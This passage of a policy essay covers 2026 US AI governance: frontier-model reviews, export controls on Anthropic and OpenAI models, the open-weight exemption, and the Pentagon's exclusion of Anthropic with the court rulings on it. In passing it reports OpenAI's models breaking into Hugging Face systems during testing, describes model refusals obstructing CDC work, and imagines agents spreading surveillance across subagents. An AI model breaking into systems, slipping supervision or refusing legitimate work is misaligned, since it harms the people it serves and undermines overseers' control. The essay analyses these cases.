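Officials have said more about why they do not want a statute. Cairncross told a security conference in August that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had completed the required process, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). He wanted "a flexible, adaptable structure" through which companies and agencies could share information and respond together to a breach. In February he had said that the internet's builders left security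 until later and that the government was trying to avoid repeating this with AI, according to Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework* (2026).

The 48-hour figure is an exaggeration, but a law that named a particular benchmark or amount of computing could soon cover the wrong models. The NSA can change its threshold without asking Congress. Some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order instead disclaims any licensing requirement, though HSF Kramer describes a voluntary framework "backed by the threat of immediate imposition of export controls". The system depends partly on that threat, because without it a developer could decline to take part and lose little.

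### From exporting goods to exporting a service

Export controls first covered goods that cross borders, such as weapons and machine tools, and later expanded to cover knowledge. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in Ohio, the law treats the company as having exported it to the engineer's home country, because the engineer could take the knowledge abroad. This is called a "deemed export".

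The government at first applied AI export controls mainly to hardware. From 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them, reasoning that a rival without chips could not train or run strong models. HSF Kramer calls the June action against Anthropic the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. The June letter expressly named deemed exports, according to the text quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

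This goes further than the case of the engineer in Ohio. A customer of a hosted model sends requests and gets back answers, or has an agent carry out a task, but doesn't receive the weights or, in most cases, any technical knowledge of how the model works. The justification has to be that export control exists to deny a capability, and that renting the capability can be as useful as owning it. A foreign intelligence service can use a model to find a flaw in a power company's software without possessing the model. And if companies in that service's country can distil the model by training their own on its answers, selling those answers also gives them part of the model's capability.

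A service is in some ways easier to control than a chip. An exporter cannot switch off a chip that has reached a smuggler, but a developer can close an account the same day and restore it later. The government still describes the risk in terms used for goods. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited an evaluation of the two models' "diversion risks," according to FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion is an old export-control term for goods reaching a forbidden user through a permitted one.

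The worry about diversion may also explain why the letter covered allies, since someone in Beijing can rent an account in Paris. The September advisory on distillation describes roughly that kind of evasion, in which users hide behind other people's accounts and addresses. But an American account would serve just as well, so a ban based on nationality excludes many harmless users and still misses some of the people it is meant to stop. Checking identities and watching for suspicious patterns of use would address diversion more directly. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also questions the letter's breadth, because Commerce cited a narrow rule on military intelligence users, and adds that the letter did not identify which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

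### Whether a cyber test is enough

People who accept all four premises can still object that the government is testing for the wrong thing, or for too little. The order's threshold is based only on cyber capabilities, so a model could fall below it and still be dangerous in biology, or pursue goals its developer did not intend and resist correction.

Supporters can reasonably defend starting with cyber, where models have already shown a dangerous skill and testers can check the result, since an attack on a test system either works or fails. Ee and Kraprayoon write that cyber is "unlikely to be the last" such field, and note that developers' own safety frameworks already track biology, persuasion and the automation of AI research. On this view, the agencies are building a procedure for one field that they can later extend to others. The Super Intelligence Force has since commissioned a study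 that covers biology and the control of models.

A cyber test may also help assess the risk of loss of control, because an agent that escapes its developer's supervision will often need to break into computers, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. But the test shows only whether a model can break in, not whether it will do so unasked. OpenAI's models also did their damage during the company's own testing, when a pre-release review might not yet have begun.

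The export-control provision on emerging technologies that Commerce cited in June is not limited to hacking, so officials could probably use it against a model that was dangerous in some other way. But they would first have to know about the danger, and the order's review would not alert them to a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at virology. CAISI's agreements might alert them, but those agreements are separate from the order's threshold and also voluntary.

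## The case for wide access and fast release

People who want models released widely and soon mostly accept that a strong model can help an attacker. But they doubt that officials can pick the right defenders to give access to, and they think the government pays too little attention to what is lost by withholding a model. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected on strategic grounds when the White House restricted GPT-5.6. He wrote that Trump had said a year earlier that the way to win the AI race was to be "pro-innovation", and added, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios.

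Investors, founders, open-weight developers, security professionals and OpenAI have made parts of this case. Their arguments support different policies, and some are much stronger than others.

### Defenders outside the list

A trusted-partner programme reaches organisations that officials or developers already know. But volunteer programmers, small consultancies and the IT staff of small towns also have software to defend. Few of them will be on the programme's list, and vetting them all could take longer than defenders' head start lasts.

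Security professionals made a related argument in their June letter supporting Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it within days, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They wrote that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders", as quoted in The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, said in SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* that attackers probably had comparable models already and, unlike defenders, were not bound by policy.

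The June shutdown took working tools from everyone at once, so the letter is weaker evidence against a short head start, in which large defenders get the model a few weeks before small ones. Small defenders may even gain from the wait. Once the company that makes a rural clinic's operating system has fixed a flaw, the clinic is safer even if it never uses the model. But that company will not fix the clinic's own badly configured network. The argument is therefore strongest against lists that last for months, and Executive Order 14409 sets no maximum length for the partners' stage.

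### What a delay costs

During a delay, users miss out on whatever the new model does better than the best one they already have. Most people probably lost little in the 13 days between the preview and general release of GPT-5.6. The loss is larger for a scientist or company with a problem that only the new model can solve.

Delays would do more harm if they slowed the development of later models. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that labs had been on a "very rapid treadmill of constant leapfrogging", and that this pressure drove progress. A fixed 30-day wait might not reduce that pressure, because it could push every launch back by 30 days and leave the gaps between launches unchanged. Unpredictable waits are worse because they may discourage developers from preparing a launch at all. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think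 tank, expects unexplained export controls to "make companies slow-walk new models", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*. Chilson adds that every model will have vulnerabilities that need patching, so the reason for withdrawing Fable 5 could apply to any of them.

How the government runs its reviews also affects how long they delay a release. In August, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That makes the tests more realistic, but a nearly finished product may sit waiting when officials could have tested an earlier version during development.

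Investors worry that a lab may be worth less if officials can delay its best product. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called government control of launches "hugely bearish". A lower share price could leave less money for research, though it is not a public harm in itself.

### Customers who cannot rely on American models

In June, foreign customers learned that Washington could end their access to an American model overnight. Nobody can cut off a customer who runs a downloaded copy. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government that holds a model's weights does not depend on a vendor's policies or finances. But many of the best downloadable models are Chinese. American restrictions could therefore push customers towards developers over whom the United States has little influence.

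Customers were already moving to Chinese models. By late June, these models held several of the top places on the usage leaderboard of OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. But Axios linked the surge to customers' efforts to cut costs, and had no evidence that they were leaving because of American restrictions. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) also attributes the appeal of Chinese models largely to price. Any company with servers can host an open-weight model, so competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

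The institute adds that American companies publish weights at irregular intervals, so developers cannot plan around the next release. It proposes giving labs the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, labs would publish capable models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. These releases would help customers worried about being cut off more than a faster launch of a closed model would, since Washington could still switch off a closed model. They might also improve security, since independent testers have found leading Chinese open models far easier to jailbreak than American ones.

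### Planning around case-by-case decisions

A company that builds products on other companies' models needs to know roughly when the next model will arrive and who may use it, but both are hard to know under the August framework. According to Axios, the text does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" capability or a national security risk. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that much of the industry also did not know who the trusted partners were. Theresa Payton, a chief information officer under the Bush administration, said nobody really understood what would put a model in the "penalty box", according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

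Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". This complaint is fair, but it supports clear rules more than unrestricted release.

In a memo to OpenAI's staff, Sam Altman rejected staged approval as a long-term model and, in the same sentence, promised to work with the government on "a more sustainable approach for future releases". He was therefore objecting to approval one customer at a time, and a published rule with a firm deadline might satisfy him.

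### Why the August framework exempts open-weight models

The White House has not published its reasons for leaving open-weight models out of the framework. People briefed on the August meetings told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as closed-source. It also says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

One explanation for the exemption is that a voluntary review could never have reached Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", which are open models from Moonshot and Alibaba. But Nvidia and Meta also publish weights, and they could volunteer as easily as OpenAI. Another explanation is that open models were less capable than the best closed ones, but then no exemption was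 necessary, because a model that scored below the threshold would have escaped review anyway.

A more likely reason is that officials wanted to encourage American open models. When Cairncross argued against a regulatory regime in August, he also said the government intended to support these models and that they had a huge role to play, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) in *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026).

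Industry had lobbied hard for the exemption. Kimi K3 had shocked Silicon Valley in July by coming close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, and the administration was considering sanctions on Chinese labs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, technology companies published an open letter urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Willison counted 235 by early August, including Amazon and OpenAI. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump, Lutnick and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the week before the White House presented the framework. The signatories got what they wanted, though the timing doesn't prove that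 lobbying produced the exemption.

The best argument for the exemption is that American reviews would slow only American releases, while Chinese developers kept publishing models and customers built on them. The best argument against it is that the exempt models are the ones nobody can withdraw after release. If reviews became mandatory, a developer could also avoid them by publishing the weights, which is the riskiest way to release a dangerous model.

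The administration's decision to exempt open-weight models suggests that it gave more weight to competition with China than to misuse, at least while open models trailed the best closed ones. A government concerned mainly with misuse would have started with open-weight models, because their release can't be undone. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, disagrees that competition with China was the main concern. He told Axios that the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so the exemption helps them too.

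Both motives may have played a part, and the policy is not settled. Mitchell reported that officials told companies the framework might later include open models. The government has also considered separate measures against Chinese models, including trade restrictions. In September, Trump again cited China in defending light regulation (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*).

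### Weights that nobody can recall

The signatories of the July letter concede the main objection to open weights, that developers cannot recall them. The longer version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), adds that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

Advocates of wide access reply that closed models are not safe either. Attackers can breach them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If a few closed models serve the whole economy, each one is a single point of failure. Open weights let many more people look for flaws and build safeguards, and they give defenders tools as good as their attackers have.

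The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models partly supports this reply. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* notes that the incident did not involve open weights. But a developer can stop a model that it runs itself, which it could not do with thousands of downloaded copies.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, responded to it in a company post. He opposes banning open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The clearest counterexample is biology, where he worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while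 a defence could take years. Amodei wants mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, but acknowledges that these would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement.

Both sides have money at stake. Sacks and other critics warn that safety rules for open models could protect the largest closed labs from competition. Lambert (2026) explains in *Open-source AI without Jensen* that Nvidia gains from open models because they make it less dependent on a few large customers that could design their own chips.

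Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, which is a strong reason to test a model first but a weak reason to ban all open-weight models. A month's delay is minor compared with a permanent mistake. The Manhattan Institute's plan includes such a test, and even the July letter endorses "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation". The sides disagree mainly about whether a failed test should block a release, and who should decide. The advocates' best reply is that an American test achieves little if a Chinese lab publishes an equally capable model without one. That depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

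### Resilience and institutional reform

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, but they draw a different conclusion. They do not argue that faster release is good in itself. If they are right about availability, keeping models away from dangerous users can't be the main defence. They therefore want to make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover from it. They call this the most neglected part of managing AI risk, and announce a non-profit research organisation, STABL, to study how society can adapt.

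Advocates of broad release would ask whether a hospital can use the newest model, and national security officials would ask whether the hospital belongs on the trusted list. Someone concerned with resilience would also ask whether the hospital can install a software fix quickly and keep treating patients if an attack shut down its computers, questions that matter whoever gets the model first.

Kapoor and colleagues do not oppose all regulation. They consider AI transformative and think that institutions need "serious reforms". They grant that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want more effective regulators, not weaker ones, so they would ask whether regulators could test drugs faster, perhaps partly through computer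 simulation. They would not assume that superintelligence will do away with trials or that the present system is fixed.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI does. This premise weakens the case for wide access, because hospitals and regulators would then also be slow to build defences, while a small group of attackers has no large institution to reform. Amodei's biological example is the hardest case, because better preparation might take years and the attack only weeks. Relying on resilience is more convincing for cyberattacks, where defenders can repair systems and restore data from backups. Even there, a short head start for defenders could be justified, because slow institutions most need the extra time.

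## The military's demand for all lawful uses

The US government restricted who could use Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, but as a customer it wants looser limits on how it can use AI models. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, insists on a contract term that allows all lawful uses of a model, even those the developer's usage policy forbids. Anthropic refused to drop two of its limits, and the department excluded the company as a supply-chain risk. Two federal courts have since ruled on that decision and reached opposite results.

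### The Defense Department's case

The department's main argument is about who answers for the use of force. Voters elect the president, Congress passes the laws that bind the armed forces, and officers who break those laws can face prosecution, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made the argument more calmly for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its product.

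The Pentagon's second argument is that Anthropic's restrictions could create uncertainty during an operation. Terms such as "mass surveillance" are open to interpretation, and a commander may have no time to settle what they mean. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told a court that in December 2025 the company's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If that is accurate, it is the best evidence for the Pentagon's complaint. The Pentagon can also object to the restrictions without wanting to do what they forbid. It has said it does not intend to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

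Officials also worry about what a developer trains into a model. Nobody can read a model's weights and list the tasks it will refuse. Michael wrote that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

### The developers' case

Developers reply that they know best where their models fail. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Michael that the company's proposed limits came from its understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that it was not second-guessing how the department runs operations. Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. An aircraft maker similarly states a maximum load without claiming authority over how the air force operates.

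The objection about reliability is strong while models make serious errors, but it would be much weaker if tests showed that a model identified targets more accurately than soldiers do. The department also knows things a developer does not, such as its rules of engagement and the conditions in which it would use the model.

The other argument is that the law is not yet adequate for AI. When officials had to assign people to watch a suspect, staffing costs limited surveillance as much as the law did. A model can search the records of millions of people and combine facts that the government may lawfully hold separately. Anthropic argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate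 levels of human judgment over the use of force". A defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress, so a contract that allows all lawful uses can become more permissive without anyone renegotiating it.

The obvious objection is that Congress should update the law, and that a private company has no mandate to fill the gap. Anthropic's best answer is that it was declining to supply a service the government could buy elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. That answer would be weaker if only one company made a good enough model, or if every supplier refused together.

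### How the talks with Anthropic failed

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. By January 2026 the usage policy for the department's work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While both prohibitions were in force, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

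In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept all lawful uses by the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

A separate dispute concerned Claude's use in a military operation overseas. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had questioned that use while talking to a software vendor. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to it, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

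Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

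The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, that ban would have applied to the cloud companies that host Claude, because they also supply the military.

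The government's lawyers later described the designation as much narrower. They told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, and that the designation would not stop them using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley. By then more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company feared that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

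### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, filing both cases on 9 March. The first law, section 3252 of Title 10, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second, section 4713 of Title 41, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology to deny or disrupt its use. The term "any person" fits Anthropic more easily, because a company is legally a person and Anthropic is hard to describe as an adversary.

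Judge Rita Lin heard the case under section 3252 in San Francisco. She blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it, and could not see what users typed. A deployed model does not update itself, so Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The two disputed limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them.

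By then the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument rested on distrust of the company. Michael wrote in a four-page memorandum, the only written rationale, that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for its speech. She wrote that the "empty invocation of national security" did not entitle officials to retaliate against critics (quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). But she said that the department was free to choose another supplier.

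The case under section 4713 went directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war.

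On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, gave three reasons to think Claude might not perform as the department needed. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into the model. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. And the dispute over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

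On speech, Katsas relied on the order of events, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and Amodei had published a long essay about AI weapons in January 2026, yet the department kept negotiating and acted only when the company finally refused the contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion. At the May hearing she had called it "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

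| Issue | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252: risk from "an adversary" | Section 4713: risk from "any person" |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not after deployment, and the department can test each new model | Yes, through restrictions it trains into the model |
| Why did the department act? | Mainly because of Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
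| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, the department gave prompt notice and then a fair chance to contest |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion lawful |

The judges disagreed partly because of the difference in wording and partly because they read the same events differently. Lin has the better evidence about models already in use. The refusal that the government stressed in her court involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Katsas is more persuasive about future models. He said at the hearing that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", and the department will keep needing new models, which Anthropic will decide how to train.

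But every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that alone creates a supply-chain risk, the government could exclude any of them. Anthropic differs from the others in openly refusing the contract term. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, although Congress's words point to different threats.

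### Where the litigation stands

The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). It did not overturn Lin's ruling, which concerned the other designation, the president's order to civilian agencies, and Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with the company.

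Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The exclusion remains in force unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes.

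A win might come too late for Anthropic to recover much of the business. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the department had nearly finished replacing Claude on its classified systems.

### OpenAI's contract and the other suppliers

Within hours of Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified work. It accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes, but said it had three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two closely match the limits Anthropic had refused to drop.

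The main difference is how the contract words the limits. In the excerpt OpenAI published, the limit on autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. If the department loosened its policy, that limit would shrink. After criticism, OpenAI added wording that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The word "intentionally" leaves open what happens when a search aimed at foreigners also collects information about Americans.

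OpenAI relies more on technical and practical controls. It said it would run the models in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and involve staff with security clearances. Amodei told his employees that the "safety layer" was "safety theater", according to a leaked memo described in the California ruling. The layer could still prove more useful than a contract term, because software can block a request as it happens, while Anthropic could not see the department's requests. But the D.C. Circuit treated this ability to block requests as a source of risk in Claude. OpenAI's legal position is safer largely because it signed the "all lawful uses" term.

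The department has tried to avoid depending on any one company. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Having several suppliers weakens each one's ability to insist on limits. Hegseth made this point to Amodei in February, saying the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Staff from two of those vendors, OpenAI and Google, nonetheless filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

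### From the Pentagon to civilian agencies

Hegseth's January order covers only his department, but similar terms are appearing elsewhere in the government. The June memorandum, NSPM-11, applies a similar rule to the national security agencies. In March the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, proposed a clause for its main purchasing schedule. Suppliers would grant an irrevocable licence to use their AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose", and the systems could not refuse work because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

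The argument about operations is much weaker for most civilian agencies, because an official who processes benefits or tax returns can usually wait a day while lawyers settle what a contract means. Civilian agencies also hold the records that make domestic surveillance possible, so the developers' worry about outdated privacy law applies at least as strongly to them. But the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention show that a developer's safeguards can obstruct legitimate public work. A clause requiring suppliers to fix mistaken refusals quickly would deal with that problem without removing every limit.

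### Maven and the strike on Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth announced the designation. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, so the department was apparently still using a model it had just declared a security risk.

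The cause of the strike is disputed. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

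Without those findings, nobody outside the government can tell whether a model proposed the school as a target, repeated an error in an old database or had no role in the strike. Old intelligence would mislead a human analyst too. Anthropic's two limits would not clearly have prevented the strike, because it took place abroad and, if a person approved it, was not fully autonomous warfare. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether those limits are the right ones.

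It does raise doubts about the protection each side offers. The department says elected government answers for the use of force, but the public still had no official explanation nearly nine months later. Anthropic says it understands how its model fails, but its chief executive could not say whether the model was involved. The developer can learn from a failure only if the department reports it.

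Maven's thousand targets in a day works out to more than 40 an hour. Many officers may have shared the work, and staff may have chosen some of the targets long beforehand. Still, a rule that a person must approve each strike means little unless that person has time to check the evidence and a real chance of noticing an error.

### When the model carries out the steps

A limit on use is easiest to apply when a model answers questions and people act on the answers. An officer who asks for a summary of a report and later orders a strike has plainly made the decision. An agent could do much more. The D.C. Circuit's opinion describes how Claude could identify an object as a military target, determine that the conditions for attack were satisfied, and launch the weapon. Many arrangements fall between the summary and the launch. For example, an agent could rank the targets and assign the weapons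 but leave the launch to a person. A commander could not tell from either "lethal autonomous warfare" or "all lawful uses" which of these arrangements a contract allows.

Surveillance raises a similar problem. An official might ask an agent to map the contacts of one foreign suspect, and the agent might search the records of thousands of Americans to do it. It could also divide the job among several subagents, each with a task that looks harmless. Mass surveillance could then occur without the official requesting it or any single subagent carrying it out. Someone would have to examine the whole record of the agents' actions to find this out, and on a classified network that record belongs to the government.

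Developers can respond mainly by writing limits on use into a contract or by training the model to refuse. With a contract, they depend on the customer to report its own breaches. A refusal is more disruptive from an agent than from a chatbot, because an agent that stops halfway through a cyber operation may leave access open or alert the target. The department's worry about reliability therefore carries more weight as models become agents.

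Using agents also gives the developers' worry more weight, because an agent's mistake can become an action before a person notices it. A workable contract would probably have to name the steps that need human approval, require logs, and let inspectors with security clearances examine those logs. If the inspectors worked for neither the commander nor the developer, they could check compliance without giving the company a say in a live operation.

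### A security risk that the government wanted to keep

The government's actions toward Anthropic in 2026 are hard to reconcile with one another. In February Hegseth threatened either to exclude the company as a danger or to force it to help because it was needed. On 2 March Michael called the company an unacceptable national security threat. Two days later he emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said the NSA had begun using it. In June the Commerce Department briefly barred foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds.

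Lin treated the earlier part of this record as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. Her inference is persuasive, because an agency that thought a supplier might sabotage its software would be unlikely to try to install more of it. A six-month phase-out is also hard to reconcile with that fear, though replacing software in the middle of a war takes time.

The record is weaker evidence against the milder claim that Anthropic is an unreliable supplier. A model can be very good at finding software flaws and still be a poor choice for a weapons system if its maker might object to how the military uses it. The government could reasonably use such a model for cyber defence, keep it from foreign rivals and buy another for targeting. But the department could have acted on that concern by choosing a different supplier for some work, without declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk.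 Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that the company's lawyer made this argument to the D.C. Circuit in May, saying that a government dissatisfied with the model could simply not buy it.

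## The case for binding law in place of executive discretion

Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon in court because Hegseth had made formal decisions under two statutes. OpenAI had much less to challenge in June, when two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6, because when a company accepts a request, there is no order for a judge to review. Two groups want Congress to replace such arrangements with binding law. Safety advocates think developers can too easily ignore the government, while critics of executive power think the president has too much freedom to direct them. Both can be right, because under a voluntary system a company can refuse a sensible safety test and an official can punish a company for refusing something unreasonable.

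Safety advocates mainly want a statute to impose duties on developers, while critics of executive power mainly want it to limit officials, so a bill can satisfy one group and alarm the other.

### Licensing in all but name

Under a licensing system, a company needs official approval before selling a product and faces a penalty for selling without it. Executive Order 14409 imposes neither. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has created the equivalent of both through separate steps, which together amount to a licensing regime even though no single step does. According to the think tank, the administration sets the standard that a model must meet, influences who gets early access, and has shown through the June export controls that it can penalize a company.

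The Center's best example is GPT-5.6. Sam Altman announced the limited preview as "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch until the government asked for something else. On 8 July, the day before general release, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light". The Center infers that OpenAI complied partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. That is plausible, but OpenAI's cooperation reportedly began before Anthropic's shutdown, so fear of export controls can't explain all of it.

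Informal licensing is in some ways worse for a developer than formal licensing. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, expect an answer by a set date and appeal against a refusal. A developer in the American system has few of these protections. Even a company that dislikes licensing might therefore prefer a statute that openly requires it.

### Secrecy and favouritism

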